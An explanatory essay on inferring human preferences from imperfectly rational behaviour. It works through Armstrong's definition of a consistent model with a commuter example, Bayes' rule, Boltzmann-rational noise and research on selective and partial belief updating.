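# Inferring human preferences from boundedly rational, partially updating behaviour: when is a model consistent?

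## Preferences, beliefs and behaviour: the concepts needed

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what they do. Economists apply it to purchases, cognitive scientists use it in experiments, and designers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it so that a machine can serve people who have never written down what they want. It is difficult because the same action can have several explanations. Suppose a commuter owns a car and lives near a station. One morning her phone warns of delays on the line, and she takes the train anyway. Perhaps she dislikes driving so much that she prefers the train even when it is late. Perhaps she would rather have driven that day, but took the warning less seriously than she should have. Or she may not have considered driving at all, because she takes the train every morning.

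In each case, an onlooker sees a woman boarding a train. If he wants to help her tomorrow, what he should do depends on why she took it. He should leave her alone if she hates driving, explain the warning if she misread it, and mention the car if she forgot she had one. What can anyone conclude about a person's preferences from her behaviour, when her behaviour also depends on what she believes and what occurs to her?

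One answer is to assume that people are perfectly rational. *Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as someone who knows every available option, foresees the consequences of each, and can work out which is best. A commuter like that could not forget the car or misjudge the warning, so only a dislike of driving could explain her choice. Real people do not reliably meet any of these conditions. Even when they act sensibly, explaining what they do requires a belief as well as a preference. Dietrich and List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), give the example of a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. He wants coffee, and he believes that Starbucks has some and the office has none. If he believed the reverse, he would stay in the office, even though he wanted coffee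 just as much.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Model of human (ir)rationality* tries to include such limits in a model of a person, and calls the model consistent when it produces the person's actions by applying those limits. Understanding this proposal requires some vocabulary from decision theory and machine learning.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

A **state** describes a person's situation in enough detail to determine what her actions are likely to lead to. For example, she might be at home at twenty to eight with a warning on her phone. An **action** is something she can do in a state, such as walking to the station or starting the car. A **policy**, written π, is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Take the train unless it snows" and "take the train on nine mornings out of ten, at random" are both policies.

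A **reward function**, written r, represents the person's preferences by assigning a number to each action in each state. A higher number means that she likes the result better. If she enjoys reading on the way to work, r is higher for a quiet train ride than for a drive of the same length. Her policy describes what she does, which may differ from what she prefers. For example, someone whose reward function is higher for driving may still follow a policy of taking the train.

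A **Markov decision process** (MDP) combines these pieces in one model of acting over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) defines an MDP by its possible states, its possible actions, a reward function, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With β = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the present state must include anything from the past that still matters.

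The **value** of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the reward the person can expect from it now plus the discounted rewards she can expect afterwards. Starting the car may bring a small immediate reward, a warm seat, but have a low value because it leads to an hour in traffic. A perfect planner chooses the action with the highest value in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the observer's problem as an MDP with the reward function removed. The observer knows the world and watches the policy, and has to infer the missing reward function, r.

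### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

People rarely know what state they are in or what will follow from an action, so they act on probabilities. The probability that someone gives a statement before seeing some piece of evidence is the **prior**, and the probability afterwards is the **posterior**. Bayes' rule says how to get from one to the other. Its most convenient form uses odds, the probability that a statement A is true divided by the probability that it is false:

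odds(A | E) = ℓ × odds(A), where ℓ = P(E | A) / P(E | ¬A)

Here E is the evidence, ¬A means that A is false, and the bar means "given". The **likelihood ratio**, ℓ, is how many times more probable the evidence is if A is true than if A is false. The odds of A after the evidence equal ℓ times the odds before it.

A man thinks the probability of rain is 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. He then sees dark clouds, which are six times more common before rain than before dry weather. His odds should become 6 to 4, a probability of 60 per cent. If he goes out without an umbrella, an observer who assumes he updated this way will conclude that he does not much mind getting wet. But if his estimate barely moved from 20 per cent, the observer has attributed to his preferences a choice he made because he still thought rain was unlikely.

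The observer uses Bayes' rule to revise beliefs about the person, who may also use it, well or badly, to revise beliefs about the world. The observer starts with a **prior over preferences**, P_R, which assigns a probability to each reward function the person might have, and multiplies each probability by how probable the person's actions would be under that reward function. Working out how probable the actions would be requires both the reward function and an assumption about how the person's preferences lead to actions.

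### Two traditions that assume near-optimal choice

For most of the history of the subject that assumption has been that people choose what is best for them, or close to it.

Economists call this approach **revealed preference**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces it to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. In the simplest version, a person finds X at least as good as Y if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. A consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that if she chooses X when Y is available, she never chooses Y and rejects X from another set that contains both. Someone violates this axiom if she picks an apple over an orange on Monday, then picks the orange and rejects the apple on Tuesday because there is also a pear.

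Sensible people break it too. The same encyclopedia entry describes a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest goes home, reversing the earlier choice between tea and home. A natural reading is that the guest's taste for tea has not changed, but the offer of cocaine has changed what the guest believes about the friend. The example illustrates a more general objection to defining preference as choice. Complicated choices, such as which university course to take, depend on what people expect the options to bring about, and a definition that mentions only choices leaves out those expectations. Most economists never fully adopted Samuelson's approach, and continued to treat preferences as states of mind.

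The simple definition has a further gap. When the commuter boards the train, she reveals a preference for the train over the car only if the car was among the options she chose from. The car was in the drive, but the onlooker has assumed that it was one of those options.

The second tradition comes from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible from a reward function that its designers supply. This works well for chess, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but much less well for cleaning a table, where the reward is hard to specify. **Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) infers the reward function instead. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, stated the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The assumption that behaviour is optimal lets the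 observer link actions to rewards. Rawat and Rust report that a team working on Google Maps used IRL to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, including how they trade traffic against distance and scenery, and used the result to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

IRL is closely related to an older field in economics called dynamic discrete choice, which studies people who repeatedly choose from a short list of options, taking the future into account. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields developed separately but use nearly the same mathematics. Economists want to predict what people would do, and how well off they would be, under a tax or price that nobody has tried yet, while IRL researchers mostly want a machine that behaves competently. A weakness of both fields is that they commonly assume people's beliefs about the consequences of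 their actions match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on adapting either method to people who reason imperfectly. They point out that a chess program can beat every human, so humans are evidently not perfect optimisers, even at a game with a known reward and fixed rules.

### Choice with noise

Nobody in either field thinks that people choose the best option every single time. The usual repair is to let them choose better options more often. A person is **Boltzmann-rational** if the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value:

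P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))

The denominator sums over all the actions a′ available in the state, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is also called softmax or, in economics, multinomial logit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use it in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, with the noise parameter α as above. At α = 0 the person chooses entirely at random, and as α approaches infinity she becomes a perfect maximiser. If two options differ in value by 1, she picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time when α = 1 and about 95 per cent of the time when α = 3.

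With two options, the choice probabilities in the formula depend only on α times the difference in value, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell mild preferences acted on carefully from strong preferences acted on carelessly. Mistakes also become rarer as the difference in value grows. At α = 1, a person takes the worse option 27 per cent of the time when the difference is 1, and less than 1 per cent of the time when it is 5.

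The formula does not settle what the randomness consists of. Rawat and Rust explain that in dynamic discrete choice the person makes no mistakes. She acts on reasons the observer cannot see, such as a heavy bag or a friend on the same train. If these hidden reasons follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped, her deliberate choices look like Boltzmann noise to the observer, and the scale of the hidden reasons, σ, corresponds to 1/α. Much of IRL instead assumes that the person likes varying her behaviour for its own sake. Bayesian IRL, which starts from a prior over reward functions and updates it on the person's actions, treats the same randomness as error in optimising. So an observer who fits the formula to a commuter's record still does not know whether the odd mornings when she drove were mistakes.

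### Random and systematic error

For many purposes that ambiguity is harmless, because random variation averages out. A bathroom scale that wobbles by a kilo in either direction has **random error**, and averaging enough readings gives a good answer. If the scale always reads two kilos heavy, it has **systematic error**, and averaging only makes the wrong answer more precise.

Suppose an observer wants to infer whether a woman prefers a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop. He starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, and he assumes that she values the place she prefers by 1 more than the other and that she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1. Each visit to the café then multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each visit to the doughnut shop divides them by the same amount. If she does prefer the café and her only errors are random, in 30 lunches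 she will go to the café about 22 times and to the doughnut shop about 8 times. The observer will then put the odds that she prefers the café at roughly a million to one.

Now suppose that she prefers the café just as much, but her route passes the doughnut shop and she gives in to the smell on 20 days out of 30. The observer calculates odds of about 22,000 to one that she prefers doughnuts. Watching her for another year makes him more confident. Letting him adjust α doesn't help, because a lower value weakens his conclusion but never reverses it.

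Evans and colleagues built a model that can avoid this mistake by allowing for a well-studied bias called hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest form of this bias, a reward d days away is valued at 1/(1 + d) of its full worth. A person who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the later sum is worth only $55 to her now, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100. Similarly, she can set out for the café intending to eat there, then give in when she reaches the doughnut shop. In one of their examples, a simulated agent ate doughnuts on two occasions out of three. A model that allowed only for random noise inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as an error. From the same evidence, their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, which is suitably cautious given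 only three meals but favours the opposite conclusion.

The improvement came from an assumption about how the agent makes decisions, and the assumption has to be roughly right. Owain Evans's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), notes that inference becomes harder when a person has inaccurate beliefs or makes inefficient plans, and harder still when the observer is unsure whether either is true. People also commonly depart from rationality in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann's examples include loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs.

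An observer who only wants to forecast behaviour can ignore most of this. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict the next cigarette almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the smoker values. The mistake becomes serious once an AI system acts on the inference, because a system that infers a preference for smoking will keep supplying cigarettes. The noise formula encourages this mistake because it implies that someone who cares a great deal about quitting would smoke only as a rare mistake. A daily habit then looks like strong evidence that the smoker cares very little about quitting.

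A system that copied what people do, without inferring their preferences, would copy the smoking as well. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that designers often want a reward function because they want a machine to outperform people or to work in situations where there is no human behaviour to copy. Such a machine has to distinguish the regularities in a person's behaviour that express what she wants from those that get in the way of it, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observation alone is not enough to do this.

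## What it means for a model of a person to be consistent

Armstrong's post *Model of human (ir)rationality* makes the assumption about how preferences lead to actions a separate part of the observer's calculations, then proposes what that assumption should contain when the person is not perfectly rational. Armstrong's observer is an AI system trying to learn what a human values, but the definitions apply just as well to the onlooker at the station.

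The post treats the person as a brain and counts her eyes and ears as part of the outside world, so the observer can know what reaches her. If she reads the warning on her phone, he knows she has read it and only has to work out how she interpreted it.

### The prior and the explanation map

The observer starts with a joint distribution, P, which gives a probability to every combination of reward function, policy and events in the world. One such combination is that she hates driving, takes the train every day and will find the line delayed on Tuesday. Leaving the events aside for a moment, the ordinary rules of probability split P into two factors:

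P(r, π) = P_R(r) × P(π | r)

The first factor is the prior over preferences, and the second is the probability that she would follow each policy if r were her reward function. Armstrong replaces the second factor with an **explanation map**, μ, which takes a reward function and returns a single policy. The map represents the observer's whole theory of how the person works, including her beliefs, habits and mistakes.

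A model that returns a single policy for each reward function can still represent uncertainty about what the person will do. Suppose the observer thinks that someone with a given reward function would either always take the train or always drive, but he doesn't know which. Armstrong assumes that the set of possible policies includes mixtures of its members, so the observer can express his uncertainty as one policy, which is to toss a coin once and then, depending on the result, take the train every morning or drive every morning. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, instead attach a distribution over policies to each reward function. In their main example, the uncertainty is about how noisily the person chooses, and the reward function and the noise level together determine her policy.

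IRL researchers call μ the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as any function from reward functions to policies. They say that a complete account of the true function would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

One of their examples shows how strongly the inferred preferences depend on the choice of μ. A traveller can take a direct train or a route with several changes, which is slightly faster if she makes every connection and slower if she misses one. She takes the direct train. If μ models people as planning perfectly and making every connection they aim for, she must dislike changing trains. If μ models people as avoiding plans that a small slip would ruin, she may care only about arriving early, just like someone who takes the other route.

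### The commuter in numbers

In a numerical example, a punctual train is worth 1 to the commuter, a late train is worth 0, and driving is worth v whether or not the train is late. The observer knows everything except v, and his prior P_R is uniform over values of v between 0 and 1. On an ordinary morning the odds of a delay are 1 to 4, so the train is punctual with probability 0.8. A warning has a likelihood ratio ℓ of 9 in favour of a delay. Each morning is a separate decision, so the value of an action is its expected reward.

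The simplest explanation map makes her an exact Bayesian who always picks the option with the higher value. After a warning, the odds of a delay rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, and the probability of a punctual train falls to 4/13, or about 0.308. That is also what the train is now worth to her. Without a warning it is worth 0.8. The map μ therefore sends every possible v to one of three policies:

| Value of driving, v | Without a warning | After a warning | Prior probability |
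|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.308 | train | train | 0.308 |
| 0.308 to 0.8 | train | car | 0.492 |
| 0.8 to 1 | car | car | 0.2 |

In Record A, the observer has watched her for one morning. Her phone showed a warning and she took the train. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the explanation map into a posterior over reward functions:

P(r | D) = P_R(r) × P(D | μ(r)) / P(D)

Here D is the observed behaviour. P(D) is the same for every reward function and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under the exact Bayesian map, Record A has probability 1 if v is below 0.308 and probability 0 if v is above it, so the observer crosses out the last two rows of the table. The observer's probability for v is then spread evenly between 0 and 0.308, with a mean of 0.154, down from 0.5 before she boarded the train.

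Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove that the probabilities of events in the world cancel out of the posterior, because they are the same whatever the person wants. The observer therefore didn't need to know how often trains on this line are late. The person's own beliefs about the trains remain in the posterior, because they are part of μ.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Bayesian IRL, which makes the same calculation with Boltzmann-rational choice in place of perfect choice. They assume that the person's policy stays the same over time, so the observer can multiply the probabilities of her separate actions. They also show that the posterior mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error, and that a helper who is still unsure of the reward function does best by acting as if the mean were the truth. A helper who relied on Record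 A would treat driving as worth 0.154, and would put the commuter on the train unless the train's chance of being on time fell below 15.4 per cent. This advice is based on only one morning, and it depends heavily on the assumption that she believed the warning exactly as much as she should have.

### Armstrong's definition

Armstrong begins with the rational case, calling the distribution P **Q-rational** if there is some set of beliefs about the world, Q, such that μ maps every reward function r to the best policy for someone who holds those beliefs and wants to maximise r. Q includes that person's initial odds and their view of what each piece of evidence means. The exact Bayesian commuter is Q-rational, and its Q contains initial odds of delay of 1 to 4 and a likelihood ratio of 9.

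Q does not have to be accurate. Someone who is wrongly sure that the train line closes on Thursdays can be Q-rational and drive to work every Thursday. But Q has to be the same for every reward function r, which rules out wishful thinking. If loving driving made people believe that trains are unreliable, their beliefs would change with r, and no single Q would describe them.

The post then relaxes this model with a list of limits and combines them in one definition. P is ({A_i, f_i, u_i, r_i}, g, L)-**consistent** if the person's actions come from applying the weighting function L to the choices μ_i(r_i) of one or more agents inside her. Each agent A_i has its own reward function r_i, selective update f_i and partial update u_i. All the agents share the same available actions, g.

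A single decision might use the symbols in the following order. At twenty to eight, a warning appears on the commuter's phone. This is the observation, and everything she saw before it is her history. The selective update f takes the observation and the history and returns the statements that she revises. It might return "my train will be late" but not "the roads will be busy, because everyone else got this warning too". The partial update u then determines how far the selected belief moves. Bayes' rule would multiply her odds by ℓ, but Armstrong's model multiplies them by u(ℓ). If u(ℓ) equals ℓ, her odds of a delay go to 9 to 4, as before.

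Next, g gives the actions that occur to her that morning. Perhaps she thinks of the train and the car, but not of cycling or working from home. Each agent chooses from this list by its own reward function. Suppose that she contains two agents with the same beliefs, one that values driving at 0.5 and one that values it at 0.1. The train is worth 0.308, so the first chooses the car and the second chooses the train. L maps these two choices and the situation to one action. If L favours the second agent on weekday mornings, she takes the train. An observer who applied the exact Bayesian map to this morning would conclude that v is below 0.308, which is true only of the second agent.

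A longer version of the definition adds meta-preferences, M, and an introspection function, I, through which she occasionally corrects her own reasoning.

Perfect rationality is a special case of the shorter definition. If she contains one agent, revises every relevant belief, moves each one by the right amount and considers every action, then there is nothing for L to weigh and she is Q-rational. Armstrong chose the other settings so that people could recognise them in themselves. In his view, human definitions determine what counts as a bias or a preference, so a model built from parts nobody understood would be of little use.

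### What the definition constrains and what it leaves open

Armstrong applies the word "consistent" to the prior P, but nearly everything in the definition concerns the explanation map, which links preferences to actions. Suppose the observer replaces his even spread over v with a strong suspicion that v is close to 0.9. His conclusions from a given record may change considerably, but the commuter's beliefs, options and way of choosing stay the same in his model, so the model is just as consistent as before. P_R affects consistency only if it excludes some preferences. For example, an observer who gave no probability to values below 0.5 could not account for Record A under the exact Bayesian map, because every v that explains it is below 0.5. An observer therefore can't use consistency to judge whether his prior over preferences is reasonable.

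Armstrong calls the post an initial foray, and much of it is unfinished. P_R is a prior over one reward function, but a person with two agents has two, and Armstrong doesn't give a prior over pairs. The definition also omits each agent's beliefs before the observation, such as the commuter's odds of 1 to 4. These beliefs have to be part of A_i, but Armstrong doesn't specify what A_i contains. He suggests several forms for u without choosing between them. The size of the update might depend on ℓ alone, on ℓ and the previous odds, or on the observation and the history as well.

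The post also leaves gaps in how to compute an action. If f selects one belief and passes over another that contradicts it, the post gives no rule for choosing with both. L has to weigh verdicts, but a verdict is just an action, which doesn't show how strongly the agent preferred it. An agent that slightly prefers the train and an agent that dreads the car give L the same verdict. The post doesn't say whether an agent ever acts by mistake, or what it does when two actions have equal value. Ties are harmless in the commuter's case, because an even spread of probability over v gives zero probability to exactly 4/13. They matter more for someone who is indifferent among many things, because she has many best policies and μ has to pick one.

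Armstrong also describes ways in which an AI's own actions could change or override the preferences it is trying to learn. These do not arise for a passive observer.

### A record that no preference explains

Record B adds a second morning to Record A. This time the phone shows no warning, and the commuter drives.

Under the exact Bayesian map, the train is worth 0.8 on such a morning, so she drives only if v is above 0.8. But she took the train on the morning of the warning, which requires v to be below 0.308. No value of v satisfies both conditions, so the exact Bayesian model is inconsistent with Record B. The table also shows this, since in Record B she takes the train after a warning and the car otherwise, and none of the three policies that μ can produce matches that behaviour.

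The example ignores what she can infer from not getting a warning. If she normally gets one before a delay, then a delay is less likely when her phone is silent, and the train is worth somewhat more than 0.8. Taking this into account would raise the v needed to explain the second morning and make the contradiction worse.

The contradiction would also remain if she started from different odds or took the warning much less seriously than she should. As long as she treats a warning as any evidence of a delay, the train is worth less to her after a warning than without one. Someone who takes the train when it is worth less and turns it down when it is worth more cannot be comparing its value with a fixed v.

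The contradiction disappears if she takes a warning as a sign that the train will be punctual. Suppose she believes that the company sends warnings on days when its staff are paying attention, and thinks the train is punctual with probability 0.7 after a warning and 0.5 without one. A v of 0.6 then explains both mornings, and she is perfectly Q-rational, although her Q is odd. The contradiction also disappears if she knew something on the second morning that the observer did not. Suppose a neighbour told her about a broken signal, and this was evidence of a delay with a likelihood ratio of 16. Her odds of a delay rose from 1:4 to 4:1, so the train was worth 0.2, and any v between 0.2 and 0.308 explains both mornings.

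These escapes are very general. Molavi (2021), in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, imagines an observer with far better data than the onlooker has. The observer can infer people's beliefs exactly from their actions, and sees a huge population of identical people before and after they receive private information, but does not know what information they received or expected to receive. Molavi proves that the observer can reject the hypothesis that these people follow Bayes' rule essentially only if they come to believe something to which they had given a probability of zero.

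In Molavi's example, everyone starts out 50 per cent sure of some statement. Later a quarter of them are 80 per cent sure of it and the rest are certain. All of them could be Bayesians, even though nobody's confidence has fallen and they seem to believe whatever they hear. They could each have assigned probability 0.4375 to receiving news that would refute the statement. Nobody received that news, so their expectations about the news were badly wrong, but they drew the right conclusions from the news they got. An observer who could also assume that their expectations were accurate could refute the hypothesis that they are Bayesians, because their later beliefs would then have to average 50 per cent, and they average 95.

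Shmaya and Yariv (2016) similarly conclude in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* that if experimenters place no restrictions on how subjects understand a laboratory study, any behaviour fits standard updating, including behaviour that looks like overconfidence or stubbornness. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) makes the point for a model of several people who share the same beliefs. Choices can refute that model, but they can't show that the people used Bayes' rule, because any beliefs that explain the choices could have come from Bayes' rule or another method.

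So the claim that some Q exists rules out almost nothing until the observer specifies what is in Q. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after recommendations from an AI, notes that Bayesian updating may have no testable implications when the data-generating process (DGP) is unrestricted and the information has no qualitative content. The commuter's warning has qualitative content, namely that the train may be late. Record B refutes the exact Bayesian model because the observer has assumed that she understood this, that she had no other news, and that v was the same on both mornings.

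Watching more people can also help test whether a model is consistent. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) considers sequences of actions that look foolish whatever the facts turn out to be, such as investing in a project and then pulling out. News that arrived between the two steps could explain why one person did this. But under suitable assumptions about what people know, such news can explain the behaviour of only a limited share of the population. If a larger share invests and then pulls out, the Bayesian model cannot explain their behaviour.

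Armstrong's other components give the observer similar freedom. If g may be anything, he can suppose that only the train occurs to her after a warning and only the car occurs to her otherwise. The model is then consistent with Record B for every v between 0 and 1, so he learns nothing about v from the record. Calling a model consistent therefore means little without saying which f, u, g and L it uses and why.

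### Exact consistency and good fit

The exact Bayesian model failed after two mornings because its predictions are definite. Most researchers would have modelled the commuter's choices as noisy, and that model would not have failed. Skalse and Abate point out that a Boltzmann-rational policy takes every action with positive probability. Any finite record of choices is therefore possible for every v, so no such record can rule the noisy model out.

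Suppose the observer keeps the same model of the commuter's beliefs but makes her Boltzmann-rational with noise parameter α = 5. She then takes the better of two options about 92 per cent of the time when their values differ by 0.5. Record B is now possible, with a probability of about 0.04 averaged over the prior. The posterior mean of v is about 0.53, close to the prior mean, and the best-fitting value is 0.55. At that value, the train was the worse choice after the warning and the car was the worse choice without it, so even the best fit implies that she made a mistake on both mornings.

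That may be true of two mornings, but suppose that she repeats the pattern 20 times, taking the train after all 20 warnings and the car on 20 mornings without one. Even with the most favourable v, the probability of this record under the model is less than 1 in 10²⁵, whereas tossing a fair coin every morning would produce it with a probability of about 1 in 10¹². A statistician would abandon the model because it fits terribly and others fit better, even though nothing she did is impossible under it. The observer could improve the fit by lowering α towards 0, but at 0 the model is equivalent to tossing a fair coin, and the observer can't use it to infer what she wants.

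A model of a person is consistent in Armstrong's sense only if its stated components produce the person's actions, so a single action they could not have produced refutes the model. Fit, by contrast, is a matter of degree. A model can fit a long record well and still have the wrong components, as when an observer treats a regular habit as a long run of accidents. A model with nearly the right components but no allowance for noise can be inconsistent because the person once got into the car by mistake.

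The noise model does become refutable if the observer knows the commuter's whole policy, including the probability of each action, instead of a finite list of her actions. Skalse and Abate adopt this idealisation by supposing that the learner has unlimited data and accepts only reward functions for which μ returns exactly the observed policy. Under Boltzmann-rational choice with α above 0, the commuter must take the train more often without a warning than after one, whatever v is. If she is in fact more likely to take it after a warning, no combination of v and α reproduces her probabilities. An observer with a finite record can only estimate the two probabilities, so he can never be quite certain which is higher.

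All of this relies on noise with a fixed shape. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2003) examines what happens without that restriction. Quantal response equilibrium is a theory of how people play games when random disturbances affect the value of each action to them. It had matched behaviour in many experiments, often very closely, and some took this as strong support. The paper proves that if the disturbances need not all be independent draws from the same distribution, the theory can perfectly match any pattern of choice in a single game, provided that every action has some chance of being chosen. This also holds for one person choosing alone.

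Their construction can be applied to the commuter. Suppose she drives on 90 per cent of mornings without a warning, and an observer claims that driving is worth nothing to her on average, while the train is worth 0.8. He says that hidden circumstances add 1 to the value of driving on nine mornings out of ten and subtract 9 on the tenth. These disturbances average zero, as they should. On the nine mornings, driving is worth 1, which is more than 0.8, so she drives. His model predicts her behaviour exactly, but so would a model in which she loves driving. A perfect fit to one kind of morning therefore gives him no reason to believe either account of v.

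Haile and colleagues suggest restricting how the disturbances may change from one situation to another, so that the model again makes predictions that data can contradict. For the commuter, the observer might assume that the hidden circumstances are equally common with and without a warning. He can still explain any frequency of driving on either kind of morning considered alone. But since a warning lowers the value of the train without changing the disturbances, it can never make her more likely to take the train. If she keeps taking the train more often after warnings, he has to change what he assumes about her beliefs, her options or her way of choosing.

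## Beliefs that are updated selectively or by the wrong amount

After the warning, the commuter may fail to update her estimate of a delay because the selective update f leaves that belief out, or she may change it by the wrong amount because the partial update u differs from Bayes' rule.

### Which beliefs change

The post includes f because nobody immediately sees everything that follows from what they know. Suppose the warning reports a signal failure at a station where the commuter never gets off. She reads and believes it, but doesn't consider that her own train passes through that station. Her odds of a delay stay at 1 to 4, as they would if she hadn't seen the warning.

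The train is then still worth 0.8 to her. Record A, in which she takes the train on the morning of a warning, shows only that v is below 0.8, and the observer's mean for v is 0.4. When he assumed she was an exact Bayesian, the same record and prior gave him a mean of 0.154.

Suppose he doesn't know whether she took in the warning and thinks it equally likely that she did or didn't. If she missed it, she takes the train for 80 per cent of the possible values of v, but if she took it in, she does so for only 31 per cent. Seeing her board the train therefore raises his probability that she missed the warning from 0.5 to 0.72, and his mean for v becomes 0.33. He can learn about her attention only because he started with definite probabilities for v. If he had already been sure that she hated driving, he would have learned nothing from her choice of the train about whether she had taken in the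 warning.

This calculation treats her attention as unrelated to her preferences, although people tend to look at what matters to them. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, use a model in which attention depends partly on what is at stake. Someone overtaking on a motorway needs to think about the car in front and the car in the next lane, but can ignore a car parked on the verge. The model gives each simplified picture of the scene, or construal, a value:

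value of C = V(s, π_C) − |C|

C is the set of objects the person attends to, and π_C is the policy that would be best if only those objects existed. V(s, π_C) is what that policy achieves in the real situation, s, and |C|, the number of objects in C, represents mental effort. The person is more likely to adopt a construal with a higher value, but habit also matters. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice on every road, while a driver from southern California may have learned to ignore it. In what Banerjee and colleagues call attention-aware inverse planning, the observer looks for the habits of attention that make the person's actions most probable.

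A simplified version of this model changes what Record A implies. Suppose the commuter takes in a warning only if doing so improves her morning by more than 0.1. If v is 0.2, the warning is useless to her because she would take the train anyway. If v is 0.6, ignoring it would leave her worse off by 0.6 − 0.308 = 0.292, so she takes it in and drives. She boards the train in Record A only if v is below 0.408, so the mean is 0.204, about half that for a commuter who missed the warning by chance. The observer therefore needs to know why she overlooks things as well as how often. Armstrong's f depends on the observation and the person's history but not on her reward function, so it can't represent this kind of inattention. The attention model, however, doesn't explain how she could know what a warning was worth before taking it in.

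Banerjee and colleagues tested their method on a small grid called DrivingWorld. The driver earns 100 for reaching a goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carries no penalty, but a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver who notices everything steers around both patches of ice. One with a moderate habit of ignoring ice crosses the first patch and avoids the second, and one with a strong habit crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover those habits from 125 trips each. They recovered the habits for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tend to notice one whatever their habits, so the habit has little effect on what they do.

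They also tested what happens when an observer mistakes inattention for a preference. They simulated 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice, then fitted a model of a driver who sees everything. The fitted model had the correct rewards for the goal, the cones and the parked cars. It could also add a bonus for driving on ice, or on ice between cones, and adjust the driver's noise and discount factor. Even the best fit was much noisier than the original driver and sometimes never reached the goal. The original driver crossed two patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted one used the first and largely avoided the second. A plausible reason is that a driver who overlooks ice expects to go straight across it, while one who likes ice still plans around the chance of slipping. The researchers chose this scenario to show that the failure can happen, and a reward function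 with a separate number for every move in every square might have fitted much better.

The method also recovered the habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. But the observer in this test knew the reward function in advance, while the commuter's observer is watching a real person and trying to infer the reward function.

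A belief can also fail to change because the person has forgotten what she saw. Zhu, Katt and Kaski, in *More Than Irrational*, model an agent who applies Bayes' rule correctly to whatever she remembers. The agent starts in a corridor, can step into a room to see an object, and must then walk to whichever of two exits shows the same object. At every step, she has a probability θ of forgetting each stored observation of the object. With θ = 0 she looks once and goes straight to the correct exit. At 0.4 she stays in the room to look several times, and at 0.7 she forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1 she picks an exit at random without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the agent who stayed liked looking at the object, or that the agent who guessed didn't care which exit she reached.

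Zhu and colleagues inferred θ from the agent's movements as they happened. After 100 steps their average error was about 0.009, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 or 30 steps. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the method could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 for some time, because the two rates produce similar behaviour. They also trained an assistant that could remind the agent of the object or, for a larger penalty, tell her where to go. It mostly left agents with good memories alone and gave more hints to the moderately forgetful ones. It gave directions to agents with θ of 0.9 or more, because they would have forgotten a reminder at once. These agents were also simulations with a known reward, and the observer knew the exact form of their forgetting.

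### How far a belief moves

Written as a formula, the simplest of Armstrong's suggestions for u is:

odds(A | E) = u(ℓ) × odds(A)

The second also takes in the odds the person started with:

odds(A | E) = u(ℓ, odds(A)) × odds(A)

With the third, which uses the observation and the history, two pieces of evidence with the same ℓ can have different effects.

Economists often use a special case of the first form that goes back to Grether (1980):

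u(ℓ) = ℓ^c

With c = 1 this is Bayes' rule. With c = 0 the belief doesn't change, which has the same effect as an f that leaves it out. The person underreacts when c is between 0 and 1 and overreacts when c is above 1.

Suppose the commuter has c = 0.5. A warning with ℓ = 9 then counts as √9 = 3, and her odds of a delay rise from 1:4 to 3:4. She now believes the train will be punctual with probability 4/7 (about 0.571), so Record A implies that v is below 0.571, with a mean of 0.286. If the observer knows only that c is between 0 and 1, and spreads his probability evenly over that range, his mean for v is 0.30.

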